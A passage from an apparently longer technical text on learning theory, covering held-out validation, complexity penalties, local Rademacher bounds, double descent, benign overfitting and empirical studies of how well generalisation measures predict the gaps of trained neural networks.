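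### A held-out validation set

The simplest method needs no measure of capacity. Set aside M examples, train K candidates on the rest, and keep the candidate with the lowest error on the M held-out examples. Once training is over, the candidates are K fixed functions, and the held-out examples are independent of them. The finite-class bound therefore applies with K in place of |H|. With probability at least 1 − delta, every candidate's risk lies within

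t = sqrt((ln K + ln(2/delta)) / (2M))

of its validation error, and the selected candidate's risk is at most 2t above that of the best candidate.

The section on capacity measures described a network with a million weights and 50,000 examples. If a developer holds out 5,000 of those examples and compares 100 versions of the network, t is 0.029 for delta = 0.05. Comparing 10,000 versions would raise t only to 0.036. For the same network, sqrt(d_VC/N) was 53 and the spectral bound was at least 580.

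The validation bound is much tighter because it covers only the K functions that training returned, not the whole class. It therefore doesn't depend on how many weights each candidate has.

Holding out examples leaves fewer for training. Holding out a tenth of the data raises the estimation error by about 5% if the error is proportional to sqrt(C/N), and by 11% if it is proportional to C/N. Multi-fold cross-validation reduces this loss by rotating the held-out part, but each test set is then part of the training data for the other folds, which makes guarantees harder to prove.

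The selected candidate's validation error is also a little lower than its true error. Among 100 classifiers that guess at random, the best will have an error of about 47% on 2,000 examples, although its true error is 50%. The bound allows for this only if the candidates do not depend on the validation set. A developer who designs new candidates after seeing the scores can overfit that set much faster than the ln K term implies, so an unbiased final estimate needs a third set of examples that was not used for any choice.

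Validation also does not show whether a small gap on held-out data comes from the architecture, the training algorithm or an easy distribution. It cannot be used to choose a restriction before training, since it requires training every candidate, and its scores do not directly show what would happen with ten times the data. A capacity formula makes a prediction on both points, even if a poor one. If later inputs come from another distribution, validation can also select the wrong restriction, as it would have with the upright shapes in ModelNet40.

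### Penalties against held-out data

In *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997) tested these approaches on a problem where they could compute every risk exactly. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true label alternates across 100 segments of equal width, and noise flips 20% of the training labels. Class d contains all functions with at most d changes of label, and exact ERM is fast enough to run.

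They compared a VC penalty, MDL, and validation on a held-out 10% of the data. The VC penalty was Vapnik's with the logarithmic factor removed, because the original was not competitive.

| Examples | Lowest risk | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to nearly 1,000 | MDL | The VC penalty selected too few label changes (about 40 at N = 500) |
| About 1,000 to 2,500 | VC penalty | MDL fitted the noise (about 650 label changes at N = 2,000) |
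| Above about 2,500 | Nearly equal | Both penalties selected about 100 label changes |

The failure of MDL is easy to reproduce with their formulas. With 2,000 examples, describing a function that fits every noisy label takes about 0.92 bits per example, while describing the true function and its mistakes takes 1.01, so MDL selects the noisy fit. With 4,000 examples, the noisy fit takes 0.91 bits and the true function 0.89, so MDL selects the true function. With 40% noise, MDL was still fitting the noise at 15,000 examples.

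The validation set never gave the lowest risk, but it stayed close to the better penalty throughout. Rescaling the penalties did not help. Halving the VC penalty reduced the error on small samples but caused overfitting across a wide range of larger sample sizes.

Lozano's *Model selection using Rademacher Penalization* repeated the experiment with a Rademacher penalty, on samples of up to 2,000. The Rademacher penalty beat the VC penalty up to about 1,300 examples and matched it beyond that. It did about as well as the validation set up to 900 examples and better with more. This is encouraging for penalties that depend on the data, but the evidence comes from one task with ten repetitions. Lozano also added the Rademacher term only once, whereas Koltchinskii's theorem requires it twice, plus a margin for error. In both experiments, then, the penalties that worked were smaller than those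 with proven guarantees.

Kearns and colleagues also proved that no penalty based only on the training error and the ratio d/N can work on every problem. Their proof uses two problems. In one, the true function is constant but the labels are noisy, so a larger class steadily lowers the training error while raising the risk. In the other, the label depends on whether the number of ones among the first N/2 input bits is odd or even. Leaving out even one of those bits makes the rule useless, so the training error stays flat until d reaches N/2 and then drops to zero. A penalty light enough to select d = N/2 in the second problem leads to overfitting in the first. Choosing d with a validation set gives a low risk in both. The two problems are artificial, and the theorem does not cover Rademacher penalties, which also depend on the inputs.

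They proved a different kind of guarantee for validation. On any given problem, the risk of validation with N examples, M of them held out, is at most the risk of any other reasonable selection method with the N − M training examples, plus a term of order sqrt(ln(N/delta)/M). This guarantee is weak only when the last few examples greatly reduce the risk. Suppose the odd-or-even rule involves 950 bits and there are 1,000 noise-free examples. All 1,000 almost certainly determine the rule. If 100 are held out, many rules fit the remaining 900 perfectly, but nearly all of them are wrong on half of new inputs, and the validation set can only show that the candidates are bad.

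## Can restricting a class increase estimation error?

Restricting a class can increase the estimation error of the function that ERM picks, sometimes by a large factor. The penalties in the previous section don't reflect this because they grow with the class, and removing functions never raises worst-case capacity. The error can rise when the restriction leaves ERM to choose between distant functions with almost equal risk. It can also rise when a model with more parameters than examples is reduced to the size at which it can only just fit the training data.

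### Two constants or an interval

Suppose the inputs don't help predict the labels, every label is +1 or −1, the expected label is 0.01, and we use squared loss. H contains every constant prediction from −1 to 1, and H' contains only −1 and +1. In a sample of N = 10,000, the average label has a standard deviation of about 0.01.

ERM over H predicts the sample average. Its estimation error is the squared distance between that average and 0.01, which is 0.0001 on average. ERM over H' predicts +1 if the sample average is positive and −1 if it is negative. Predicting +1 has risk 1.98 and predicting −1 has risk 2.02, so the wrong choice increases the risk by 0.04. The sample average is negative about 16% of the time, so the average estimation error is about 0.0063, over sixty times as large as for H. The average generalisation gap also rises, from 0.0002 to 0.0097.

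Rademacher complexity does not detect the difference. H is the convex hull of H', so both classes have a complexity of 0.008.

| N | Average estimation error, H' (−1 or +1) | Average estimation error, H (any constant) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0063 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 0 | 0.000001 |

With this average label, the restriction raises the estimation error only for sample sizes between roughly 50 and 125,000. On larger samples, ERM over H' almost never makes the wrong choice. But for every N, an average label of 0.75/sqrt(N) gives an estimation error of about 0.68/sqrt(N) over H', while the estimation error over H never exceeds 1/N.

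The restriction also adds 0.98 to the approximation error, so at N = 10,000 it raises both parts of the excess risk.

### Only the functions near the best one matter

ERM compares functions by their average losses on the same examples. If h and g (the best function in the class) have nearly the same loss on most examples, chance affects both averages alike and the comparison is precise. The Bernstein condition requires this of every function whose risk is close to that of g. For some constant B and every h in the class,

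average of (loss of h − loss of g)² ≤ B·(R(h) − R(g))

For the interval, B = 16 is enough for any average label. For the two constants, the losses differ by 4 on every example while the risks differ by only 0.04, so B must be at least 4²/0.04 = 400. As the average label approaches zero, the required B grows without limit.

Local Rademacher complexity uses this condition. It is the Rademacher complexity of only those functions whose mean squared distance from g is at most r. For linear functions of d independent features with variance one, these are the functions whose weight vectors lie within sqrt(r) of the best one, so the norm formula gives a local complexity of about sqrt(r·d/N).

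If d = 10 and N = 10,000, the bound on the estimation error at r = 1 is 0.032, ignoring constants. For a convex class with squared loss, the estimation error is at least the learned function's squared distance from g, so that squared distance is at most 0.032. We can therefore set r = 0.032, where the local complexity is 0.0056, and this becomes the new bound. The next two rounds give 0.0024 and 0.0015, and the bounds converge to d/N = 0.001. The global bound was of order sqrt(d/N), so the rate has improved from 1/sqrt(N) to 1/N.

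Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, proved that under the Bernstein condition, the estimation error of ERM is at most a constant times the fixed point of the local complexity, plus a term of order 1/N. The constant is 705 when their version of the condition holds with B = 1, so 705·d/N falls below sqrt(d/N) only above about 500,000 examples per feature. They attribute the 705 to a technical step in the proof and expect that more work would lower it considerably. They also gave a version of the bound for convex classes that needs only the training data, because it centres the ball on the learned function instead of on g.

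A weaker condition, with B·(R(h) − R(g))^β on the right-hand side and β between 0 and 1, gives an intermediate rate of N^(−1/(2−β)), as van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015) explain in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*. For β = 1/2, the rate is N^(−2/3). In classification, label noise often determines β. Suppose g is the Bayes classifier and no input has more than a 40% chance of the less likely label. Each disagreement with g then adds at least 0.2 to the risk at that input, so the condition holds with β = 1 and B = 5.

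### Why convexity helps

A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of its functions. With squared loss,

R(h) − R(g) = average of (h − g)² + 2 · average of (h − g)·(g − y)

If the class is convex, the last average cannot be negative. Otherwise, a small step from g towards h would stay in the class and lower the risk, so g would not be the best function in it. The excess risk of h is therefore at least its mean squared distance from g. For bounded functions and labels, the average squared difference in loss is at most a constant times that mean squared distance, which gives the Bernstein condition.

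In *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss*, Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998) compared how many examples are needed to bring the estimation error below t. For convex classes of finite pseudodimension, the number grows like 1/t, up to a logarithmic factor. They stated that for non-convex classes, any algorithm that returns a function in the class needs on the order of 1/t² examples.

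Their proof for non-convex classes had a gap, which Mendelson and Williamson (2002) reported in *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes*. The same paper shows that non-convex classes still allow fast rates for "most" targets, depending on how far the target is from one with more than one best approximation in the class. Mendelson (2008), in *Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm*, identified the incorrect step as the claim that every non-convex class has a bounded target with more than one best approximation. If such a target does exist, no algorithm confined to the class can guarantee a faster rate than the slow one.

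Mendelson also gave a simpler argument for ERM, which works even without label noise. It starts with a target that has two equally good approximations in the class and moves the target a distance of order 1/sqrt(N) towards one of them. That approximation is then slightly better, but chance can easily hide the difference in a typical sample of size N. The example with two constants works the same way. The constants tie when the average label is 0, and the example uses an average of 0.01, which is 1/sqrt(N) for N = 10,000. As in the lower bound for VC classes, the hard target changes with N.

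If the restricted class still contains g, every remaining function satisfies the Bernstein condition with the same B, even if the class is no longer convex. A restriction that adds no approximation error therefore cannot eliminate the fast rate in this way.

In very rich classes, convexity is not enough. For linear functions with a norm limit and unlimited dimension, Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) showed in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* that 1/sqrt(N) is unavoidable in general, even with squared loss. Up to logarithms and constants, their bound on the estimation error is

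C/N + sqrt(R(g)·C/N)

where C is the capacity. A restriction lowers C but can raise R(g). With C = 100, N = 10,000 and R(g) = 0, the bound is 0.01. If halving C raises R(g) to 0.25, the bound becomes 0.04, so half the capacity comes with four times the bound.

### Predicting from outside the class

An algorithm can recover the fast rate by returning a function outside the class. Audibert, in *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation*, notes that if the goal is to do nearly as well as the best of a finite list of fixed predictors under squared loss, picking one predictor from the list is in general not optimal. Lecué, in *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification*, proved that for lists of binary classifiers and sufficiently convex losses, even penalised ERM is slower than methods that average the classifiers with suitable weights.

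Running ERM over all weighted averages instead requires estimating too many weights when the list is long. According to *Empirical risk minimization is optimal for the convex aggregation problem* (Lecué, 2013), the estimation error with M predictors and N observations is of order M/N for M up to sqrt(N), and of order sqrt(ln(eM/sqrt(N))/N) for larger M. This is the best possible rate for competing with the best weighted average, but the error is larger than necessary for competing with the best single predictor.

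The star algorithm first finds the predictor on the list with the lowest training error. It then adds every weighted average of that predictor with one other on the list, and returns the weighted average with the lowest training error. With the constants −1 and +1, these averages include every constant from −1 to +1, so the algorithm returns the sample average and its risk is close to 1 instead of 1.98. *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation* (2021) shows that this method gives any class the guarantee that a convex class would have, up to constants.

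| Method (squared loss) | Competes with | Order of the error | N = 10,000, M = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM over the list | Best predictor on the list | sqrt(ln M/N) | 0.021 |
| ERM over all weighted averages | Best weighted average | M/N | 0.010 |
| Star algorithm | Best predictor on the list | ln M/N | 0.0005 |

Other methods also achieve the last rate. Lecué and Mendelson run ERM over the weighted averages of a subset of predictors chosen using the data, and *Optimal learning with Q-aggregation* (2013) keeps all the weighted averages but adds a penalty. The star algorithm is also simple to run because it checks only M − 1 pairs. *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (2026) describes it as an option for applied researchers with a set of candidate models.

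Van Erven and colleagues show that choosing a function outside the class has no inherent advantage in convergence rate when the best function in the class is also the best among all weighted averages of functions in the class.

### Least squares near the interpolation threshold

So far the restricted class was always able to miss some of the training labels. A different problem arises in models with more parameters than examples. Consider least squares with k independent Gaussian features of variance one and noise of variance σ². If k exceeds N, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, and a common choice is the one with the smallest norm. Gradient descent started from zero also arrives at that solution. The risk that comes from fitting the label noise is

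σ²·k/(N − k − 1) for k < N − 1

σ²·N/(k − N − 1) for k > N + 1

The first line is the formula used in earlier sections. The second is derived the same way, with the N × N matrix XXᵀ in place of the k × k matrix XᵀX. The mean of the inverse of XXᵀ is the N × N identity divided by k − N − 1, and the trace of the identity is N.

Both expressions become very large near k = N, the interpolation threshold. At the threshold, only one weight vector fits the data, and its weights must usually be huge to reproduce the noise. With many more features than examples, small changes to many weights can reproduce the same noise, and these largely cancel on new inputs. For N = 100 and σ² = 1, the noise adds 0.11 to the risk with 1,000 features, 11 with 110 features, and 1.0 with 50.

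To see the effect on total risk, suppose the label depends equally on 1,000 features whose squared weights sum to 1, with N = 100 examples and σ² = 0.1. The restricted models use k of these features, and as before, the omitted ones act as extra noise. When k exceeds N, the smallest-norm fit also fails to capture a fraction 1 − N/k of the signal in the features it uses, because 100 examples determine the weights in only 100 directions.

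| Features used | Approximation error | Estimation error | Excess risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.91 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| 110 | 0.89 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 1.01 | 1.81 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cutting the model from 1,000 features to 110 raises the estimation error twelvefold. The full model has the lowest excess risk in the table, but it still performs poorly. For comparison, predicting zero for every input would have an excess risk of 1.

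Unlike the loss of fast rates, this increase can occur even when the smaller class contains the true function. Suppose the true function respects a symmetry that reduces the 1,000 weights to 110 free ones. Refitting within the smaller class has no approximation error, but its excess risk is 1.20, compared with 0.91 for the full model. Averaging the full model's predictions over the symmetry, as Elesedy and Zaidi do, never raises the risk, so here it gives a lower risk than refitting.

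### Experiments on double descent

As a model grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this curve double descent in 2019. They contrasted the classical regime before the peak with the modern one after it. They also found signs of the second fall outside neural networks, including in decision trees.

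Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found similar curves in deep networks, as the networks grew and as training continued. They also found that, for a network of fixed size near the threshold, more training examples could increase the test error. In the least-squares formula with 1,000 features, raising N from 500 to 900 likewise increases the contribution of the noise from 1.0σ² to 9.1σ², because it brings the threshold closer to the size of the model.

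Neal measured the variance of networks directly and split it in two. One part is the variation between networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and the other is the variation between training sets after averaging over starting weights. The part due to starting weights is substantial in small networks but falls steadily with width beyond the threshold. In wide networks the total variance is much lower, and most of it comes from the choice of training set. Some curves show a hump in variance at small widths, roughly where the double-descent peak would be.

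These results contradict an influential 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues, which stated that variance grows with network size. Neal re-examined the paper's measurements and concluded that they had never been strong evidence for this claim. However, changing a network's width is only one way to change a class, and Neal does not claim that the bias-variance trade-off fails for every model.

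### When fitting the noise does little harm

A model can fit noisy labels exactly and still have risk close to the lowest possible value. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call this benign overfitting. In the cases they review, the learned function is the sum of a simple part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise but hardly affects predictions on new inputs. They say that, for smallest-norm least squares with features that are not heavy-tailed, benign overfitting requires most of the variation in the inputs to lie in a few directions and the rest to be small in total and spread over very many directions.

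A rough calculation shows why all of this is needed. It assumes N = 1,000, five strong features of variance one that determine the label apart from noise, and 100,000 weak features of variance 0.0001 that are unrelated to the label. The weak features have a total variance of 10. In the smallest-norm solution, they act like a penalty of that size on the strong weights, shrinking them by only about 1% because 10 is small compared with N. Noise adds about σ²·5/1,000 to the risk through the strong weights and about σ²·1,000/100,000 through the weak weights. The total is only about 1.5% of σ², even though the model fits every noisy label.

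Removing all the weak features leaves ordinary least squares with five weights and lowers the noise contribution slightly, to 0.5% of σ². Removing only 99% of them leaves 1,005 features for 1,000 examples, which is near the threshold, and raises the contribution to roughly 250σ², far above its value in the unrestricted model.

Large models do not always show benign overfitting. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally important features, the variation has no strong directions, and the smallest-norm solution misses 90% of the signal. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin also describe a kernel method that cannot overfit benignly while the input dimension stays fixed.

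### Is the norm the right measure of capacity?

Double descent looks like a failure of capacity measures only if we measure capacity by the number of parameters. Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, argue that beyond the threshold the relevant capacity is the norm of the weights, which falls as the model grows. Adding features cannot raise the smallest norm that fits the data, because any weight vector that fits with 110 features still fits when we add more features with zero weights.

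The norm must be combined with the size of the inputs, as in the capacity B²r². In the example with 1,000 features, the average squared norm of the solution times the typical squared norm of an input is about 1,220 with 110 features, 202 with 200 features, 125 with 500 and 111 with all 1,000. The excess risk also falls as features are added, from 11.9 to 0.91. But even the lowest of these capacities exceeds the number of examples, N = 100.

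Lee and Cherkassky tested a formula for the VC dimension, h = min(‖w‖², k) + 1, where k is the number of features. For a model with no training errors, they put h into the bound

test error ≤ (3h/N)·(ln(N/h) + 1)

This formula has h/N rather than its square root, as in the realizable case. They trained classifiers on 800 images of the digits 5 and 8, using random features. For least squares, the test error peaked at about 800 features, where the model first fits every label. A support vector machine, which is trained to have a large margin, already made no training errors with about 100 features. The threshold therefore depends on the training method as well as the parameter count. With 2,000 features, least squares had a squared norm of 3.3 and a test error of 3.7%, while the formula gives about 10%. When they trained all the weights of a wide network, the squared norm of its output layer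 was 2.3 and the test error was 3.1%.

The formula follows the shape of the curves well, but it is not a guaranteed bound on the error. Lee and Cherkassky chose the constants because they matched experiments, and the worst-case constants are larger. A smaller set of constants fitted clean data better but underestimated the error on noisy data. The formula for h assumes that every feature vector has a norm of at most 1, but they rescaled each feature to between −1 and 1, so a vector of 2,000 features can have a norm of up to about 45. They also measured the norm of the weights after training, so a guarantee would need a union bound over possible norms.

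In Lee and Cherkassky's experiments with randomly corrupted labels, the models beyond the threshold did worse than the best small model. They suspect that reports of better performance after the second descent come from large data sets with few wrong labels.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin also treat the smallest-norm solution as central, but they doubt that uniform convergence can explain benign overfitting. With noisy labels, a model that fits the training data exactly has zero empirical risk and a risk of at least σ², so its generalisation gap is at least σ² however well it predicts. In the example with five strong features, the gap is about 1.015σ². A norm-based bound twice as large as this gap would allow a risk of about 2σ², so it would be too loose to show that fitting the noise was nearly harmless. They conclude that any analysis of benign overfitting must make stronger assumptions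 about how the data arise.

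## How well do these measures predict the gaps of trained networks?

A capacity measure can be useful for trained networks in several ways. Its bound may lie below the trivial value, which is 1 for the gap and the error rate of random guessing for the risk. It may rank networks correctly, giving higher values to networks with larger gaps, even if the values are far too large. It may also rise and fall with the gap when one thing changes, such as the depth or the optimiser. A bound of 0.5 for every network would be below 1 but could not rank them. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, therefore list the size of a bound separately from its response to changes in the data, the training set size, the architecture and the optimiser.

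### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained standard networks without changing any settings. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for networks trained without weight decay or altered copies of the images.

| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
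| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

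The small Inception network has a gap of 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones, although the model class, the images and the number of examples are the same. A bound that depends only on these three things and holds for every distribution has the same value for both sets of labels, so it must be at least about 0.90 for the true labels too, however much its constants are improved.

For a two-class version of the task, the Rademacher bound is vacuous for the reason given earlier: a class that fits random labels almost perfectly has a complexity close to 1. The VC bound is also vacuous if the class can fit every labelling of the 50,000 images, because d_VC is then at least N. One random labelling does not prove that. But Zhang and colleagues also constructed a ReLU network with only 2N + d weights that can fit any labels on N distinct inputs with d features, which for these images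 is about 102,000 weights. It projects the inputs onto a line and places the kink of one ReLU just before each point. Each unit then affects only the points to its right, so one can set the output weights one at a time from left to right. (This network has 50,000 hidden units, so the result does not directly cover the networks in the table.)

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if training only ever reached a small, simple part of the class, random labels should have produced a high training error, which they did not. Training may still reach simple functions when the labels follow a pattern and complicated ones when they do not. A measure computed from the trained weights can reflect this difference. For example, the normalised margins of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky separated true labels from random ones.

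Common penalties did not restrict the class enough either. With dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.2% of the random labels. With the true labels, training without dropout, weight decay or the altered copies of images lowered its test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

### Ranking thousands of networks

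Even vacuous bounds might rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, 2019) tested this on 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks covered every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Repeated runs and a second data set, SVHN (images of house numbers), brought the total above 10,000. They compared more than 40 measures and stopped training every network at the same training loss, because differences in loss would otherwise have predicted the gap.

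Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of networks that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. Tau is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. A measure can score well by reflecting only one setting. For example, a measure based only on depth, with networks of equal depth ranked at random, would score 0.362. They therefore also computed tau among networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this average.

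| Measure | All pairs | One setting varied, average | Only depth varied | Only learning rate varied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VC dimension (bound) | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.67 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.72 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
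| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| True gap plus random error of 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Deeper networks usually had smaller gaps, but VC dimension grows with depth, so it misranked about 95% of the pairs that differed only in depth. Removing layers to reduce the gap would usually have increased it. The spectral bound misranked about 77% of all pairs, partly because dropout tends to increase the norms of the weights while reducing the gap. These results are consistent with the theorems, because an upper bound on the gap can rise while the gap itself falls.

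The best measure was a form of sharpness, which describes how easily small changes to the weights spoil the fit. It is based on the largest change, relative to each weight's size, that keeps the training error within 10% even in the worst direction. A network that tolerates less change has higher sharpness. When the compared networks differed in only one setting, this measure did slightly better than a baseline that used the true gaps with a random error of 0.02 added, but it did much worse than that baseline over all pairs of networks.

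Jiang and colleagues also tested how much each measure adds once some of the settings are known. Sharpness did best of the measures they tested, but for the least favourable choice of up to two known settings, it removed only about 5% of the remaining uncertainty about which of two networks had the larger gap. For comparison, the true gap with added noise removed 16%.

### What the averages hid

A tau of 0.8 can mean that a measure is right 90% of the time under every change of settings, or that it is always right for nine changes and always wrong for the tenth. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN to distinguish these cases. They changed the learning rate, width, depth, training set size or data set one at a time. For each change, they trained ten networks with the old setting and ten with the new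 one, compared all 100 pairs, and discarded differences small enough to be chance. They made about 1.6 million such comparisons.

For each of the 24 measures, there was at least one change for which it ranked every pair wrongly. This is a harsh standard, since one failure among many changes is enough, so the results for each type of change are more useful:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the number of examples grew. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms rose instead, mostly for small, shallow networks.
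- **Depth.** Many measures failed for most changes. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth rose from three to four and failed completely from four to five.
- **Width.** Only 328 of 4,000 changes had an effect on the gap that was clearly larger than chance, and every measure had a near-total failure among them.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

The learning-rate result differs from the table above, where distance from initialisation ranked changes in learning rate mostly backwards. The two studies used different settings, and most of the networks in the earlier one used dropout. So a measure's score, good or bad, may apply only to the kind of network it was tested on.

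### Bounds that grow with more data

A bound of order sqrt(C/N) shrinks as N grows if C stays fixed, but a norm measured after training does not stay fixed. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks on MNIST, updating the weights after every example. The test error fell roughly as N^(−0.43). The distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as N^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to N. As a result, the spectral bounds grew at least as fast as N^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error falls by a factor of about 3.3, while the bounds rise by a factor of about 6.6 or more. Larger batches made the problem less severe.

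Nagarajan and Kolter proved that in some cases no measure of the weights can help if the proof relies on uniform convergence. In their main example, each input has two parts. The first is 2y·u, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector with squared length 1/N. The second is Gaussian noise in D dimensions, with a squared length of about 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step. Its weights on the first part become 2N·u, and its weights on the second part become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by that example's label.

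On a new input, the first part adds 4y to the score, and the second adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 32·sqrt(N/D). When D = 1,000N, this standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier is wrong on fewer than one in 20,000 new inputs. On a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise vector, which adds another 32y, so the training error is zero.

If the noise part of every training example is reversed and the labels are kept, the score becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, which is wrong on every example. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed sample was exactly as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound need not hold on a small share of samples, say up to a quarter, but that share is too small to include one sample from every such pair. The bound must therefore hold on both some sample and its reversal. The classifier trained on the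 original has a risk near 0 and an empirical risk of 1 on the reversal, so the bound has to be close to 1.

This holds even if we restrict the class to the functions that the algorithm returns, all of which have risk close to zero. No smaller class would contain all of these functions, so restricting the class further cannot make the bound useful.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and each input's label was the sphere it lay on. Test error fell as the training set grew to about 65,000 points. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points.

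The result may not apply to one-sided bounds, because the empirical risk in the reversed sample is far too high, and a guarantee only needs to rule out one that is far too low. However, existing proofs generally control both sides, and Nagarajan and Kolter showed that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in their examples. They did not use weight decay or other explicit penalties, and such penalties might make uniform convergence work again.

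### Applying uniform convergence to a substitute

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. Choose a substitute q that behaves much like the learned function h but depends less on the details of the training set. The gap of h is then

[R(h) − R(q)] + [R(q) − R_emp(q)] + [R_emp(q) − R_emp(h)]

and only the middle term needs uniform convergence.

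They tried this on an artificial example much like Nagarajan and Kolter's. Each input is a string of bits, and the label shows whether at most half of them are ones. The learned classifier is wrong only on the opposites of its training inputs, in which every bit is flipped. Its risk is practically zero, but it gets every example wrong on a sample of those opposites. The substitute discards the first k bits of each training input and averages the classifier over all ways of filling them in. This spreads each error over many inputs, so it has little effect on the error on any sample, and it leaves the average risk unchanged. With 100 bits, N = 10,000 and k = 30, their formula bounds the average gap of the original classifier by 0.00013.

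The same method applies to the benign overfitting of the previous section. The substitute is then the smallest-norm fit to the training inputs with noise-free labels. Negrea and colleagues proved that no class likely to contain the actual fit has a useful uniform bound, but that the class of substitutes has one under the conditions for benign overfitting. The last term includes the gap of about σ² that comes from memorising the noise.

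This seems a fair defence of uniform convergence as a step in a proof, but it does not provide a measure for a real network, because nobody has the noise-free labels. Bazinet and colleagues use a related method that can be computed. They train a simpler model with a good guarantee and use unlabelled examples to bound how often it disagrees with the network.

### Why no formula can be tight everywhere

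Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that when N is at most half the VC dimension, no formula can accurately estimate the risk from the training set and the learned function for every algorithm and distribution. This holds even for formulas that aren't based on uniform convergence. Every formula has an error of at least about 1/8 in some cases, even if the class contains a perfect function. The eight-layer network described earlier shatters 10.9 million points, so 50,000 examples is far below half its VC dimension.

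A simple argument gives the same figure. Suppose the data come from d_VC equally likely points that the class shatters, the training set covers at most half of them, and the learned function fits the training set perfectly. The function's risk is 0 if it also labels every unseen point correctly, but about 1/4 or more if coin tosses decided the true labels of those points. The formula receives the same training set and function in both cases, so it gives the same estimate, which must be wrong by at least about 1/8 in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues find that such failures affect at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution in their analysis.

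Knowing the algorithm helps in some cases. For example, if the algorithm returns the same function whatever the data, the training error is an excellent estimate of the risk. But they also proved that if an algorithm can learn a rich enough family of functions, no formula can always estimate its risk well. If an algorithm learns enough odd-or-even rules like the one described earlier, each using a different set of bits, no estimate can always be within 1/4 of the risk.

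A held-out set avoids the problem by using extra data. The theorem also allows a bound to be tight on ordinary photographs if it uses some fact about photographs or about how the algorithm behaves on them. It is debatable how many published bounds the theorem covers. Gastpar and colleagues argue that it covers norm-based bounds for large networks, but acknowledge that others may disagree.

### Small changes in training

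Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested whether measures stay stable when the network's performance does. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. They changed only the optimiser or the learning rate, which barely affected the test error.

| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm on the smallest samples | Trend as the training set grows |
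| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | About 100,000 | Falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | About 0.1 | Changes direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | Falls by four orders of magnitude |

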